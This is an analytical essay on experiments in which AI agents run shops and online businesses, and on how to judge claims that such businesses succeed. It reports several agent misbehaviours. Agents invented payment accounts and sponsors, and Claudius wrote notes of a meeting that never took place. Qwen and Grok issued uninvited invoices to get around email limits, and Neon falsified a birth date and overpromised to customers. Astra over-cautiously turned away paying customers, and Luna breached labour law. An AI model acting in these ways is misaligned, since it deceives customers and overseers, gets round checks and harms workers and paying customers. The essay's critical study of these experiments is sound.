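Moneywise, citing The New York Times, reports that Altman wrote in an email that he had won his betting pool after the rise of Medvi, a company that sells weight-loss drugs online. Medvi has two employees, Matthew Gallagher and his brother Elliot. The well-known $1.8 billion figure is a projection of its 2026 sales, not a valuation.

A company's valuation can far exceed its sales. Investors valued the security start-up Orca at $1.2 billion when it had about $4 million in annualised revenue, a multiple of 300, according to Clark's *‘Truly extraordinary’: Unicorn Startups Boast 300X Valuations*. The business newsletter Every sets the bar for a one-person company at $100 million in annual recurring revenue, which investors might value at ten times as much. At that multiple, Orca would have been worth $40 million.

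That multiple would value Medvi at $4 billion on its 2025 revenue of $401 million. But software companies keep most of what they charge, whereas Medvi has to pay for drugs and doctors. Telecare Aware's *NY Times’ highly questionable but glowing–and viral–portrait* gives Medvi's reported profit for the year as $65 million. At 15 times profit, the company would be worth $975 million, just short of $1 billion.

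Manifold's *What will be the first one-person company to reach a $1 billion* takes the valuation from a funding round, a secondary market or a share price. This matches how people use the term, but a small investment in a funding round can set a high valuation. For example, a friend who pays $1 million for 0.1% of a company values it at $1 billion. Requiring a minimum investment from someone unconnected with the founder would prevent this, and Every's revenue rule would add a check that the company has customers.

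The Manifold question calls contractors "the biggest loophole". It disqualifies a company that uses them in place of employees, and its author decides borderline cases. Medvi would be a difficult case even if Elliot Gallagher left because, according to Drug Discovery and Development, it also uses contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies. eMarketer's *Fake doctor ads ignite firestorm for GLP-1 marketer* describes the company as a middleman that does the marketing and leaves clinical care, prescribing, pharmacy work and logistics to partners.

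Banning all outside services would be unreasonable, since every company buys electricity and legal advice. Manifold's question *Will there be a billion-dollar company with only one person by 2040?* rules out outsourcing "core activities", but people could disagree about which activities are core. It also requires a listing on the New York Stock Exchange, which nothing in Amodei's forecast supports. It might be better to count the hours that outsiders spend working specifically for the company. If these total more than, say, 2,000 a year, the company has the equivalent of a second employee.

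Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will a company with 1 employee achieve a $1 billion valuation* (2025) put the chance of such a company before 2030 at 6%. Others attribute to Amodei a forecast of 70% to 80% for 2026 alone. The gap could come partly from different definitions of "employee".

Even a clear success would not show how much AI contributed to it. Medvi sells drugs for which demand has grown quickly, and Telecare Aware compares it with Hims, a much larger rival that grew in the conventional way. To judge AI's contribution, one would want to know how Medvi's growth compares with that of similar sellers that use less AI, and how many more people Medvi would have had to hire without it. Amodei's forecast, as he worded it, requires only one employee and $1 billion, so a boom in one product could make it come true even if his reasons for it were wrong.

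### When $100 billion in profit defined AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once used profit to decide whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once AGI arrived, so a great deal of money depended on the definition. Their 2019 contract, which became public as a trial exhibit, defined AGI by ability, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

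The profit test came later. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, which relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the report, under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit condition as adding to the older definition rather than replacing it.

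Court documents make the size of the figure more believable, though they do not confirm the definition itself. Microsoft's planning papers from early 2023 included a target of $92 billion in returns on its OpenAI investments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

This makes sense as a contract term, because it protects investors from losing their rights before OpenAI can pay them, but it is a poor test of AI. "Ability to generate" does not require anyone to have earned anything, so the accounts alone cannot show whether the condition has been met. The reported figure is a total with no time period, though Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* treats it as annual. A company making $10 billion a year would reach the total in ten years, and could do so by selling subscriptions to a useful chatbot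 while thousands of employees made the decisions.

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement with OpenAI, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The companies amended the deal again in April 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" and up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence runs through 2032. Tech Trenches reports that before this change, a finding of AGI would have ended the payments. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

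Two companies with strong reasons to get the definition right, and ample legal help, ended up using calendar dates and a sum of money, which are much easier to check.

### A checklist for new claims

1. Who earned the money: an agent, a person using agents, or a company that sells AI?
2. Is the figure profit, revenue, a run rate, a bank balance or a valuation?
3. Does it include the model bill, wages, refunds and everything that the organisers supplied free?
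4. How much money did the agent start with, and how long did it take?
5. Was the business legal, and could the profit have come from one lucky bet?
6. What did people do, including vetoes, repairs and work by contractors?
7. Who outside the company has seen the accounts and the agent's log?
8. How many attempts were there, and where are the results of the others?
9. Did similar businesses without AI grow as fast?
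10. For a forecast, what is the deadline, and who decides whether it came true?

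## Shops run by AI agents

Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of several real shops, starting with a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs builds the systems, employs the staff and supplies most of the figures. Reporters have visited the shops and interviewed the workers, but no outside accountant has published an audit of the books.

### Project Vend's first month

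In early 2025 an agent called Claudius, running on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed the office shop for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. It could search the web, and it kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

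Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. They also secretly acted as the wholesaler, so Claudius's emails never reached a real supplier. The experiment therefore tested whether Claudius could choose products, price them and handle customers, but not whether it could buy from real suppliers.

Claudius was good at finding products. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers. It took up an employee's suggestion to sell unusual items by pre-order, and it refused orders for sensitive items.

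Claudius was bad at making money from what it found. One customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online in the US, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal. Others then asked for metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought cubes that it had priced below cost. Customers also talked Claudius into discounts and a few gifts, and for a time it told them to pay into a Venmo account that did not exist.

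An employee pointed out to Claudius that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes but was offering them again within days. Repeating a mistake is more worrying than any single bad price, because an agent that does so won't improve with experience.

On the night of 31 March Claudius also began to write as though it were a person. It described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah, and threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee corrected it. The next morning it promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. The episode ended after Claudius wrote notes of an invented meeting in which security explained its behavior as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic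 doesn't know what triggered the episode. A real supplier who received such messages might well have stopped dealing with the shop.

Anthropic showed the loss only in a chart. It concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. It blamed missing tools and the model's training as a helpful assistant, which made Claudius too willing to grant requests. Anthropic could test this explanation by improving the tools and trying again.

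### Newer models and an AI chief executive

For the second phase, Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, according to Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up, *Project Vend*. It got a web browser for comparing suppliers, software for tracking customers and orders, and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so every purchase went through a person, who could stop a bad one.

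The shop expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. As the phase went on, weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. This was progress, though on a small scale. In one internal message, the quarterly sales target was $15,000, of which the business had reached $2,649.20. By then the shop was evidently selling most things for more than it paid, but it is unclear whether it made a profit after the cost of running the models, which Anthropic's written account does not mention.

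Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which give up the whole price, whereas discounts give up only part of it. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Cash's arithmetic was also unreliable. Its message about the $15,000 target gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

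Anthropic suspects that the business may have become profitable despite Cash. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. This matters for Amodei's idea that one person could direct a hierarchy of agents, because a manager agent will miss many of its staff's mistakes if it makes the same ones.

Giving Claudius a checklist helped more than giving it a boss. Anthropic instructed it to look up the cost and delivery time before quoting a price or delivery date, so prices rose and customers got more realistic dates. Assigning custom clothing and other merchandise to a separate agent, Clothius, also helped. Many of these products made a decent profit, as did some of the tungsten cubes after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave them itself. Some of the improvement came from Anthropic's employees, who had grown tired of asking for discounts, rather than from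 the agents.

The agents were still easily led into legal trouble. Cash was ready to lock in a January price for 400 pounds of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. In both cases, the shop's customers were employees who pointed out the legal problem, which ordinary customers would not do.

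### The newsroom trial

Anthropic and Andon Labs then installed a machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters tried the setups from both phases. The agent had to order stock, set prices and make a profit, but the reporters quickly manipulated it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* reports that they talked it into giving away its entire inventory and it went bankrupt.

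Most people who want a bag of crisps will not argue with the machine for hours, so the trial is a poor guide to how an agent would do in an ordinary office. It is a better guide to online shops, where an agent that negotiates by text and can be talked into giving away goods would soon attract people who make a living by exploiting it. The profitable weeks in Anthropic's offices therefore depended partly on who the customers were.

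### Andon Market

By spring 2026 Andon Labs considered vending machines "too easy" for the best models, according to a launch post quoted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and put an AI agent named Luna in charge. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April. Luna first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the founders planned to replace the model whenever a better one came out. By July it ran on Claude Fable 5.

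Luna has far more power than Claudius had. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that it controls a payment card, email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras, and etailment also lists banking and bookkeeping. Before the shop opened, Luna found painters on the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It also designed the brand and arranged rubbish collection and a security system. News Anyway reports that it held about 20 job interviews by video call with its camera off, and rejected computer science and physics students because they had never worked in a shop. Most of this worked, and the tasks were much more varied than those the vending machine required.

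An Andon Labs employee, Leah Stamm, acted as Luna's main human contact. Separate software compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks a rule. Staff have had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law, etailment reports.

Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and that it asks "the Board" about broken tools and strategic questions. This is weak evidence, because a model can write this whether or not it is true. The post was a reply to a request for logs of human and AI decisions, which would be much more informative.

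SFist (2026) reports that Luna failed to schedule any staff for opening day. According to Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026), Luna also approached a job candidate in Afghanistan, kept ordering too many candles, and told callers that it had ordered tea, which the shop does not sell.

Luna's choice of stock and prices probably did more damage, and would make it hard to make a profit even with perfect staff scheduling. Luna charges $48 for *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a history book that normally costs $25. One worker said that many of the products come from Amazon, where customers can order them themselves.

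### What the shop has lost

Soon after the shop opened, Luna predicted that it would make a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. They were right, as the shop had still not made a profit by mid-August.

The press figures seem to conflict. Entrepreneur's "down $62,000" would leave the shop with $38,000, but *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a LobsterBlog newsletter post, gives a balance of $61,186 in mid-August. LobsterBlog is a weak source that mostly comments on other outlets' reporting, but its figure fits the September balance in etailment. The simplest explanation is that the shop was down *to* $62,000 and Entrepreneur left out the "to".

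| Date in 2026 | Reported figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late April | About $13,000 lost | bzh.life, citing Bloomberg |
| August, after four months | "Down $62,000", probably the balance | Entrepreneur, citing The New York Times |
| 15 August | $61,186 left | LobsterBlog |
| Mid-September | A little over $60,000 left; revenue and model costs of about $20,000 each | etailment |

The balance hardly changed between August and September on these figures, although the last two rows may be the same reading rounded differently. If the shop paid its own rent, the balance should have fallen by several thousand dollars, so the lack of change is further evidence that Andon Labs pays the rent.

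A rough estimate of the full loss over the first five months requires assuming that one clerk works eight hours a day at $25 an hour and that the goods cost half of what customers pay.

| Item | Five months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20,000 | Reported |
| Rent | −$37,500 | Reported monthly rate |
| Running the model | −$20,000 | Reported |
| Wages | −$30,000 | Assumed |
| Cost of goods sold | −$10,000 | Assumed |
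| Result | −$77,500 | |

Unsold stock, painting and fittings would add to the loss. If the estimate is roughly right, the shop has lost about twice the $40,000 implied by its balance. Entrepreneur's figure of $62,000 would then be closer to the true loss, though probably by coincidence.

### Whether a person would have done better

The lease might have ruined a human owner too. With rent of $250 a day, a shop that keeps half of each sale has to sell $500 worth of goods a day to cover the rent. Even an owner who worked the counter unpaid and used no AI would have needed almost four times Luna's sales of $130 a day. After paying for the AI model and one clerk, the shop needs sales of about $1,160 a day to break even, or nine times its actual sales.

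A good shopkeeper might have reached $500 with better stock and sensible prices, but might also have refused the lease. Luna could not refuse it because people had already signed it. Andon Labs has no similar shop with a human manager, so nobody can separate the effect of the agent's mistakes from the effect of the location's cost.

Publicity gave Luna an advantage over an unknown newcomer. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs, and admits that his own article helps do that. Some visitors must come because an AI runs the shop, and Luna sells them branded merchandise. An ordinary shop with the same stock would probably sell less, which makes $130 a day look even worse.

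Barmann's view is a little unfair to the founders, who told Observer that they don't want a chain of AI-run shops but think such businesses are coming anyway. But they do have less reason than most owners to fix a failing shop, because they never expected it to make much money and instructive mistakes are useful to a company that tests AI systems. They also intend to continue for all three years of the lease, so an outsider can't judge from the shop's survival whether the business is viable.

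The shop is better evidence that an agent can keep an organisation running. For months Luna has ordered goods, drawn up rotas and instructed staff. This work requires some of the memory and planning that Suleyman thought in 2023 AI still needed.

The clerks remember some things for Luna, their AI boss. Entrepreneur reprints a remark by one of them, Kaia Rivera: "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation". Another told Pirate Wires (2026) that the job was the easiest he had ever had and that Luna was "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried that the shop made no money.

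### The employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts

Luna's most publicised decision was to dismiss the worker who kept arriving late. Its handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal if the lateness continued, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). An employee late for 17 of 23 shifts would normally have three late arrivals within about four shifts. But weeks passed before Andon Labs prompted Luna to look for the policy, which it had forgotten.

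The accounts differ on how much Andon Labs influenced Luna's decision to dismiss the employee. Andon Labs wrote that it "had to remind her to act", which suggests a small role. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning. A member of Andon Labs' staff then told it that the employee had already had warnings, and it agreed to dismissal after further prompting. LobsterBlog, citing TIME, reports that the manager made clear that they wanted the employee dismissed.

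If Scottish Legal News is right, Luna's change of recommendation was reasonable, since earlier warnings are a good reason to go further, but Luna should already have had that information. Stan reports that Luna itself had been issuing warnings and arranging extra training for months, while LobsterBlog reports 27 late arrivals and no warnings. In every account, a person noticed the problem, raised it and carried out the dismissal, so this is hardly an example of an AI managing staff alone.

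Luna remained lenient after moving to a newer model, Claude Fable 5. In July, an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue". When an employee asked for a small advance on her wages, Luna offered to send it by Venmo, although it had no Venmo account. Claudius had invented a Venmo account a year earlier.

Other models might be stricter. Andon Labs replayed the dismissal scenario with seven of them. LobsterBlog also reports that when the interests of staff and business conflicted, GLM 5.2 sided with the employee 63% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74% of the time. According to etailment, Petersson has said that more ruthless models made more money in tests. He doesn't regard this as good news, and he praises Luna's kindness to its staff.

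A stricter manager would have saved this shop little. Luna approved every request for time off, and LobsterBlog reports that seven requests made at short notice left a shop closed. Even if each one cost Andon Market a full day's sales, the lost revenue would be about $900, less than four days' rent. The greater danger is that an unsupervised agent could incur legal penalties far larger than its sales. LobsterBlog reports that Luna let an employee work every day in May, in breach of California labour law.

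### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the first orders. Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, it suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

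Mona did better at recruitment. It advertised a barista job at the café, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). As in San Francisco, the agent handled work done through messages and documents fairly well, but made mistakes about the physical shop that anyone standing in it would have noticed.

These reports concern stock and staff, so they don't help in judging whether the café can make money. The café is also not a fully independent test of what Andon Market showed, because the same company designed both experiments. Luna and Mona may well share any weakness in the company's instructions or memory tools.

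## Online businesses started by AI agents with real money

One early experiment began in March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, when a designer named Jackson Greathouse Fall told the model to turn $100 into as much money as possible without breaking the law. Fall called the project HustleGPT and carried out the plan himself, because GPT-4 had no tools for doing so. The model proposed a website, Green Gadget Guru, that would recommend eco-friendly products and earn commissions on sales. Fall's posts about the project spread widely, and within days the business had more than $1,000 in cash, mostly from followers who wanted to invest, not from customers. The site never became a lasting business.

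By 2025 agents could do some of the work. That spring, the agents in the AI Village, a public project in which several agents share a group chat and each has its own computer, raised about $2,000 for charity. This is weak evidence about earning, because donors expect no product in return. The agents also needed correcting. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a thank-you email to donors but made up the address, and a person had to explain why debugging would not get it delivered.

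Andon Labs also gave each of four AI agents an online radio station and $20, according to Webmasto's *Yapay zeka ajanları şimdi de radyo yayını yapıyor*, a Turkish article based on a Business Insider report. In five months, the only income was a $45 sponsorship that Gemini sold. Grok also claimed to have sponsors, but they did not exist. The article's opening summary says the agents made a profit on their own, although all four used up their starting money. Running four models for five months almost certainly cost far more than $45.

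### An app, $350 and 24 hours

Before its test of seven agents, Bottleneck Labs put a single agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in charge of GutCheck, an iPhone app already in the App Store with 61 users. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* lists the agent's resources as a Mac mini with administrator rights, an email address, $250 in a bank account and $100 on a virtual card. After 24 hours, the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the agent had $250.50 of the money left.

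The company puts the loss at $447, which is more than the agent had available to spend. Its balance fell by only $99.50, the price of a single purchase. The other $347.50, approximately, is probably the cost of running the model. An agent sends much of its history back to the model at every step, so the bill grows quickly. This agent made 1,129 tool calls and used 320.7 million input tokens, or about 284,000 per call.

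If the $347.50 was the whole model bill, the agent's model use cost about $1.08 per million input tokens. The seven agents in the later experiment cost nearly ten times as much per token. Different model prices or a different way of counting tokens may explain the gap, but the $347.50 may also be only part of the bill, in which case the first experiment lost more than $447.

The $99.50 went to a service that recruits people to test apps. The agent ordered 50 testers and set up the campaign so that they had an incentive to pay for GutCheck. If this had worked, the app would have recorded sales financed from its own bank account. The agent also sent many emails to people who had signed up to test the app. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours, starting with an offer of $4.99 a year and ending by making the app free.

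The instructions were partly to blame. They told the agent to "Grow this business as much as possible, now" but did not mention profit, so an agent that gave the app away to gain users was arguably following them. The agent also ran into technical problems. The bank's system for issuing cards did not work, and the login for the other card had expired. Bot checks kept the agent off Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors on Apple's and Meta's advertising systems made it hard to buy advertisements. Google Chrome then used up the computer's memory, and the agent lost three hours to the resulting crash.

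The last of these failures is the best evidence of the agent's own ability, because the agent had full control of the computer and never noticed the problem. The broken card would have stopped a human owner too, but a human would have easily passed the bot checks.

The agent found one honest way around them. It asked the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome whether it could promote the app on the group's forum, and he agreed. When a bot check blocked the post, the agent asked him to publish it instead, and he agreed again. This was sensible marketing, but it depended on a stranger being willing to help unpaid.

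### Seven agents and 2,797 emails

The second experiment removed some of these obstacles. Each of the seven agents had 72 hours, an unlocked Mac mini, a browser service that could get past bot checks, and its own account with the payment company Stripe. Bottleneck Labs reports that they still earned nothing from outsiders. The only money that came in was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid to itself.

Hardly anyone saw what the agents were selling. Their paid advertisements appeared 76 times in total, and their websites had 11 genuine visitors. Even if 4% of visitors normally buy something, 11 visitors would produce no sales about 64% of the time. The lack of revenue is therefore very weak evidence about the quality of the products, and much better evidence that the agents couldn't find customers.

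Instead of advertising, the agents relied mainly on unsolicited email. Grok chose to sell a CV-rewriting service called ApplyBoost because job seekers "pay for that pain point immediately". It collected about 780 addresses from threads on the technology forum Hacker News and emailed people there who were looking for work. One of them complained publicly about getting about three emails a day. GPT-5.6 Sol sent only 20 messages, offering to repair companies' landing pages within 48 hours, and got no response.

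Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 caused the most trouble. It built CodeProbe, a service that checks publicly available software for problems, and sent free reports to the software's owners. When its email provider limited its messages, it bought a subscription from a second provider, which also blocked it. Stripe emails a customer whenever a business issues an invoice, so the agent then issued 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work that nobody had ordered. Grok did the same, billing $81. When Bottleneck Labs found out, it stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

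In its reasoning, Qwen considered whether sending an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". Such invoices make it hard to judge agents by their financial results. The invoices averaged $247, so if only two of the 50 recipients had paid by mistake, the seven agents would have taken in $494, more than the $360 they spent on everything except inference. The experiment would then have shown a profit before inference costs, all of it from false bills.

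Almost every agent also spent most of its time waiting, because it had told its software to pause before the next step. Meta's Muse waited for more than 40 hours without a break. These businesses had almost no visitors, so the agents had plenty of useful work to do, and they made little use of their supposed advantage of being able to work day and night. Waiting does save money on inference, and it can be sensible when an agent expects replies.

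### Two businesses run in public

Running Unattended is a slower and more careful experiment. An agent called Tally has 60 days to reach $10,000 in revenue from a budget of $100. According to Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, Tally's owner opened the accounts, supplied a prepaid card and left the business decisions to the agent. Tally works in a few scheduled sessions a day and remembers earlier sessions only through text files. Its rules forbid spam, fake reviews and pretending to be human, which rules out most of the methods the Bottleneck Labs agents tried.

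Tally's first product was a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. Buyers had little apparent reason to pay for it, since Tally had not yet sold anything. On the second day, Tally found another AI that had been offering similar kits for about 200 days and had no revenue. Tally noted the risk but kept the product for the time being.

Revenue was still zero on 12 October, the fifteenth day, according to Running Unattended's *Week 2 of an AI-run business* (2026). The site had received 131 visitors in two weeks. Two people had opened the checkout page, and neither had paid. At that rate of traffic, the site would get about 560 visitors in 60 days, and nearly half would have to buy the $39 guide for Tally to reach $10,000. If 4% bought it, revenue would be about $875.

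Tally had changed its plan by then. It scored 27 ideas, partly on whether people were already paying for something similar, and chose shader packs, which are sets of visual effects for developers who use the Godot game engine. One comparable pack had raised about $11,700 from 642 buyers, or about $18 each. Checking for existing sales is a better way to choose a product than guessing, but one successful pack is a poor guide to what a new seller will earn. The page for Tally's packs had 19 views in its first few days.

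The trial was due to run until 26 November, so its outcome can't be judged from the first two weeks. In that time the agent worked reliably, completing all 52 of its scheduled sessions, and reported its failures plainly. It was perhaps too careful with money, as it had spent none of its $100 budget even though its main problem was that few people knew about it. Somebody else was evidently paying for the model, because the 52 sessions had used none of the budget.

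An agent named Earendel did far better, according to its owner, who gave it $50 and the goal of buying its own computer. Within a week of launching its products, it had made $880 from 26 sales, and the owner ordered a Mac mini. That is more than 17 times the starting money. Suleyman's test requires a lower multiple and allows much more time.

However, the buyers seem to have been paying partly for the story. They could pay $12 or more for Earendel's paid product, so 26 sales at the minimum price would have brought in $312. Buyers chose to give the other $568 or so. Five sales, the largest for $185, made up almost 60% of the total. After the project, the owner also showed the computer's arrival in a live video. Supporters who like an agent's goal may well pay $150 for a $12 product, but there are not enough of them to produce $900,000, and they are less likely to do it for the thousandth agent.

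Earendel still shows that an agent can take in a few hundred dollars with little starting money, if its owner's account is accurate.

### Make Me a Million-Bench

Andon Labs designed a larger test in which no agent had a sympathetic goal to advertise. Make Me a Million-Bench began on 30 November 2026 with three of the newest models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Each one started five businesses and ran them for 77 hours. Faisal reports that every business had $1,000, a bank account, Stripe payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and that the agent could create other agents to help.

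There were four rules for the businesses:

- They could not contact strangers who had not asked to hear from them.
- They had to give refunds easily.
- They had to deliver within 24 hours.
- They had to sell something that a customer could not get simply by asking a chatbot.

The first rule excluded the spam and invoices of the Bottleneck Labs experiment. The last one excluded the products that are easiest for a language model to make, such as a generic CV or business plan. The delivery rule and the short run together excluded the kind of business Suleyman described in 2023, in which an AI designs a product and has a factory make it.

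All 15 businesses lost money. The losses Andon Labs lists for the individual businesses add up to $2,742, which matches Faisal's total. Adding each model's revenue to its loss gives what its businesses must have spent.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Loss | Implied costs | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,013 | $1,711 | $203 |
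| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 | $1,410 | $256 |
| All three | 12 | $826 | $2,742 | $3,568 | $183 |

None of these figures includes the cost of running the models. Astra's total of $447 matches the loss in the GutCheck experiment only by coincidence.

All 15 businesses ended with less than the $1,000 they started with, and Astra came first because it did very little and so lost the least. It spent $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and turned away people who wanted to pay because it read the 24-hour rule too strictly. Andon Labs said Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy".

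Declining to spend money on a bad idea is a business skill, but a ranking by profit over three days can't distinguish an agent that recognises bad opportunities from one that can't find good ones. Astra turned away willing customers, which suggests that its caution was at least partly a weakness.

Neon, by contrast, completed tasks that the other models tried to pass to a person, but it twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form and promised customers things it did not have yet. Fable refused to enter a false date, calling it "a false statement about identity". Because an agent has no date of birth, it may be unable to open some accounts without lying. A test that measures only money therefore rewards dishonesty unless somebody reads the logs.

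Neon's willingness to act did not help it sell. It spent $1,410 and made one sale, while Fable spent $1,711 and made 11, or about $156 per sale. Spending alone can't explain the difference in sales. The products could explain much of it, since each model had only five ideas and one popular idea can produce most of the sales.

The agents' independence is also uncertain. The rules allowed no human help, yet Astra filed 21 requests for it. If people at Andon Labs answered some of them, the agents did less on their own than the rules required. If nobody answered, Astra may have lost sales while it waited.

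There was no human comparison group either. Most new businesses run by people would probably lose money in their first 77 hours, when the owner has paid for advertising but has no returning customers or reviews. The Christmas season may have helped or hurt the results. One of Fable's businesses, Santa Picked Up, made four of the 11 sales, and it would presumably have to close or change its product in January.

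### How close Fable came to breaking even

All 12 sales came through Google Ads, where businesses bid to appear beside search results. People who click on these ads have just searched for something related, so the agent doesn't have to persuade people who had shown no interest. This may explain much of the difference from the Bottleneck Labs agents, which had only 11 visitors. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, so its 11 sales came from about 650 clicks.

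Businesses run by people typically convert about 4% of such clicks, according to Faisal. If Fable had done as well with the same clicks and the same mix of products, its revenue would have been:

$698 × 4 ÷ 1.7 ≈ $1,642

Its costs were about $1,711, so the loss would have been about $69 instead of $1,013. It would have needed a rate of about 4.2% to break even.

Bad luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 1.7% and 4%. At a true rate of 4%, Fable would have made about 26 sales on average, and the chance of getting 11 or fewer would have been around one in a thousand. But the agent's skill may explain only part of the gap, because a typical rate includes established companies with reviews and known names. A person would also find it hard to reach 4% with a three-day-old website.

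The assumed mix of products also matters, because two of Fable's businesses brought in almost all the revenue.

| Business | Sales | Revenue | Costs | Average price | Cost per sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-code reports for builders | 4 | $316 | $450 | $79 | $113 |
| Same-day funeral programmes | 2 | $338 | $841 | $169 | $421 |
| The other three businesses | 5 | $44 | $420 | $9 | $84 |

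The most promising of the four businesses sold reports that builders need for permits and are used to paying for. With two more sales at no extra cost, it would have taken in $474 against costs of $450. The other three would have lost money even with several times as many customers, because each sale brought in only about $9. Even at a 4% conversion rate, Fable would have stayed far from breaking even if most of the additional sales had been of these cheap products.

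Counting inference makes the result much worse. The inference bill for the 77 hours is not public, but two other experiments allow a rough estimate. The seven Bottleneck Labs agents cost about $400 each over 72 hours, and Luna's bill of about $130 a day comes to roughly $420 over 77 hours. If each of Fable's five businesses cost $400 to run, inference for all five would have cost $2,000.

| Fable's five businesses | Actual conversion (1.7%) | Typical conversion (4%) |
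|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $698 | $1,642 |
| Costs other than the model | −$1,711 | −$1,711 |
| Running the model (assumed) | −$2,000 | −$2,000 |
| Result | −$3,013 | −$2,069 |

On these assumptions, Fable would have needed to convert about 9% of clicks. The real cost of 15 more sales would also be higher, because the agent has to run the model to prepare each report or programme and may have to print or deliver something.

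Optimists can fairly reply that a business's first three days are its most expensive. The agent had to choose a product, build a website and write the advertisements, and would not have to repeat most of that work in the second month. Models also get cheaper. If the model bill fell to $50 per business for each later 77-hour period, a 4% conversion rate would leave Fable about $320 short, and better advertisements could plausibly close that gap.

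Andon Labs concluded that the best models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion because the agents ran on Pion, its platform for autonomous companies. Observer quotes Petersson as saying, "Our vision is to automate everything, every part of the organization". Still, the company did publish the unfavorable result that all 15 businesses lost money. If compute costs are excluded, "getting close" is a reasonable description of the building-permit business, but it is too generous for the 15 businesses as a whole, which took in 23 cents for every dollar they spent.

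### From break-even to $1 million

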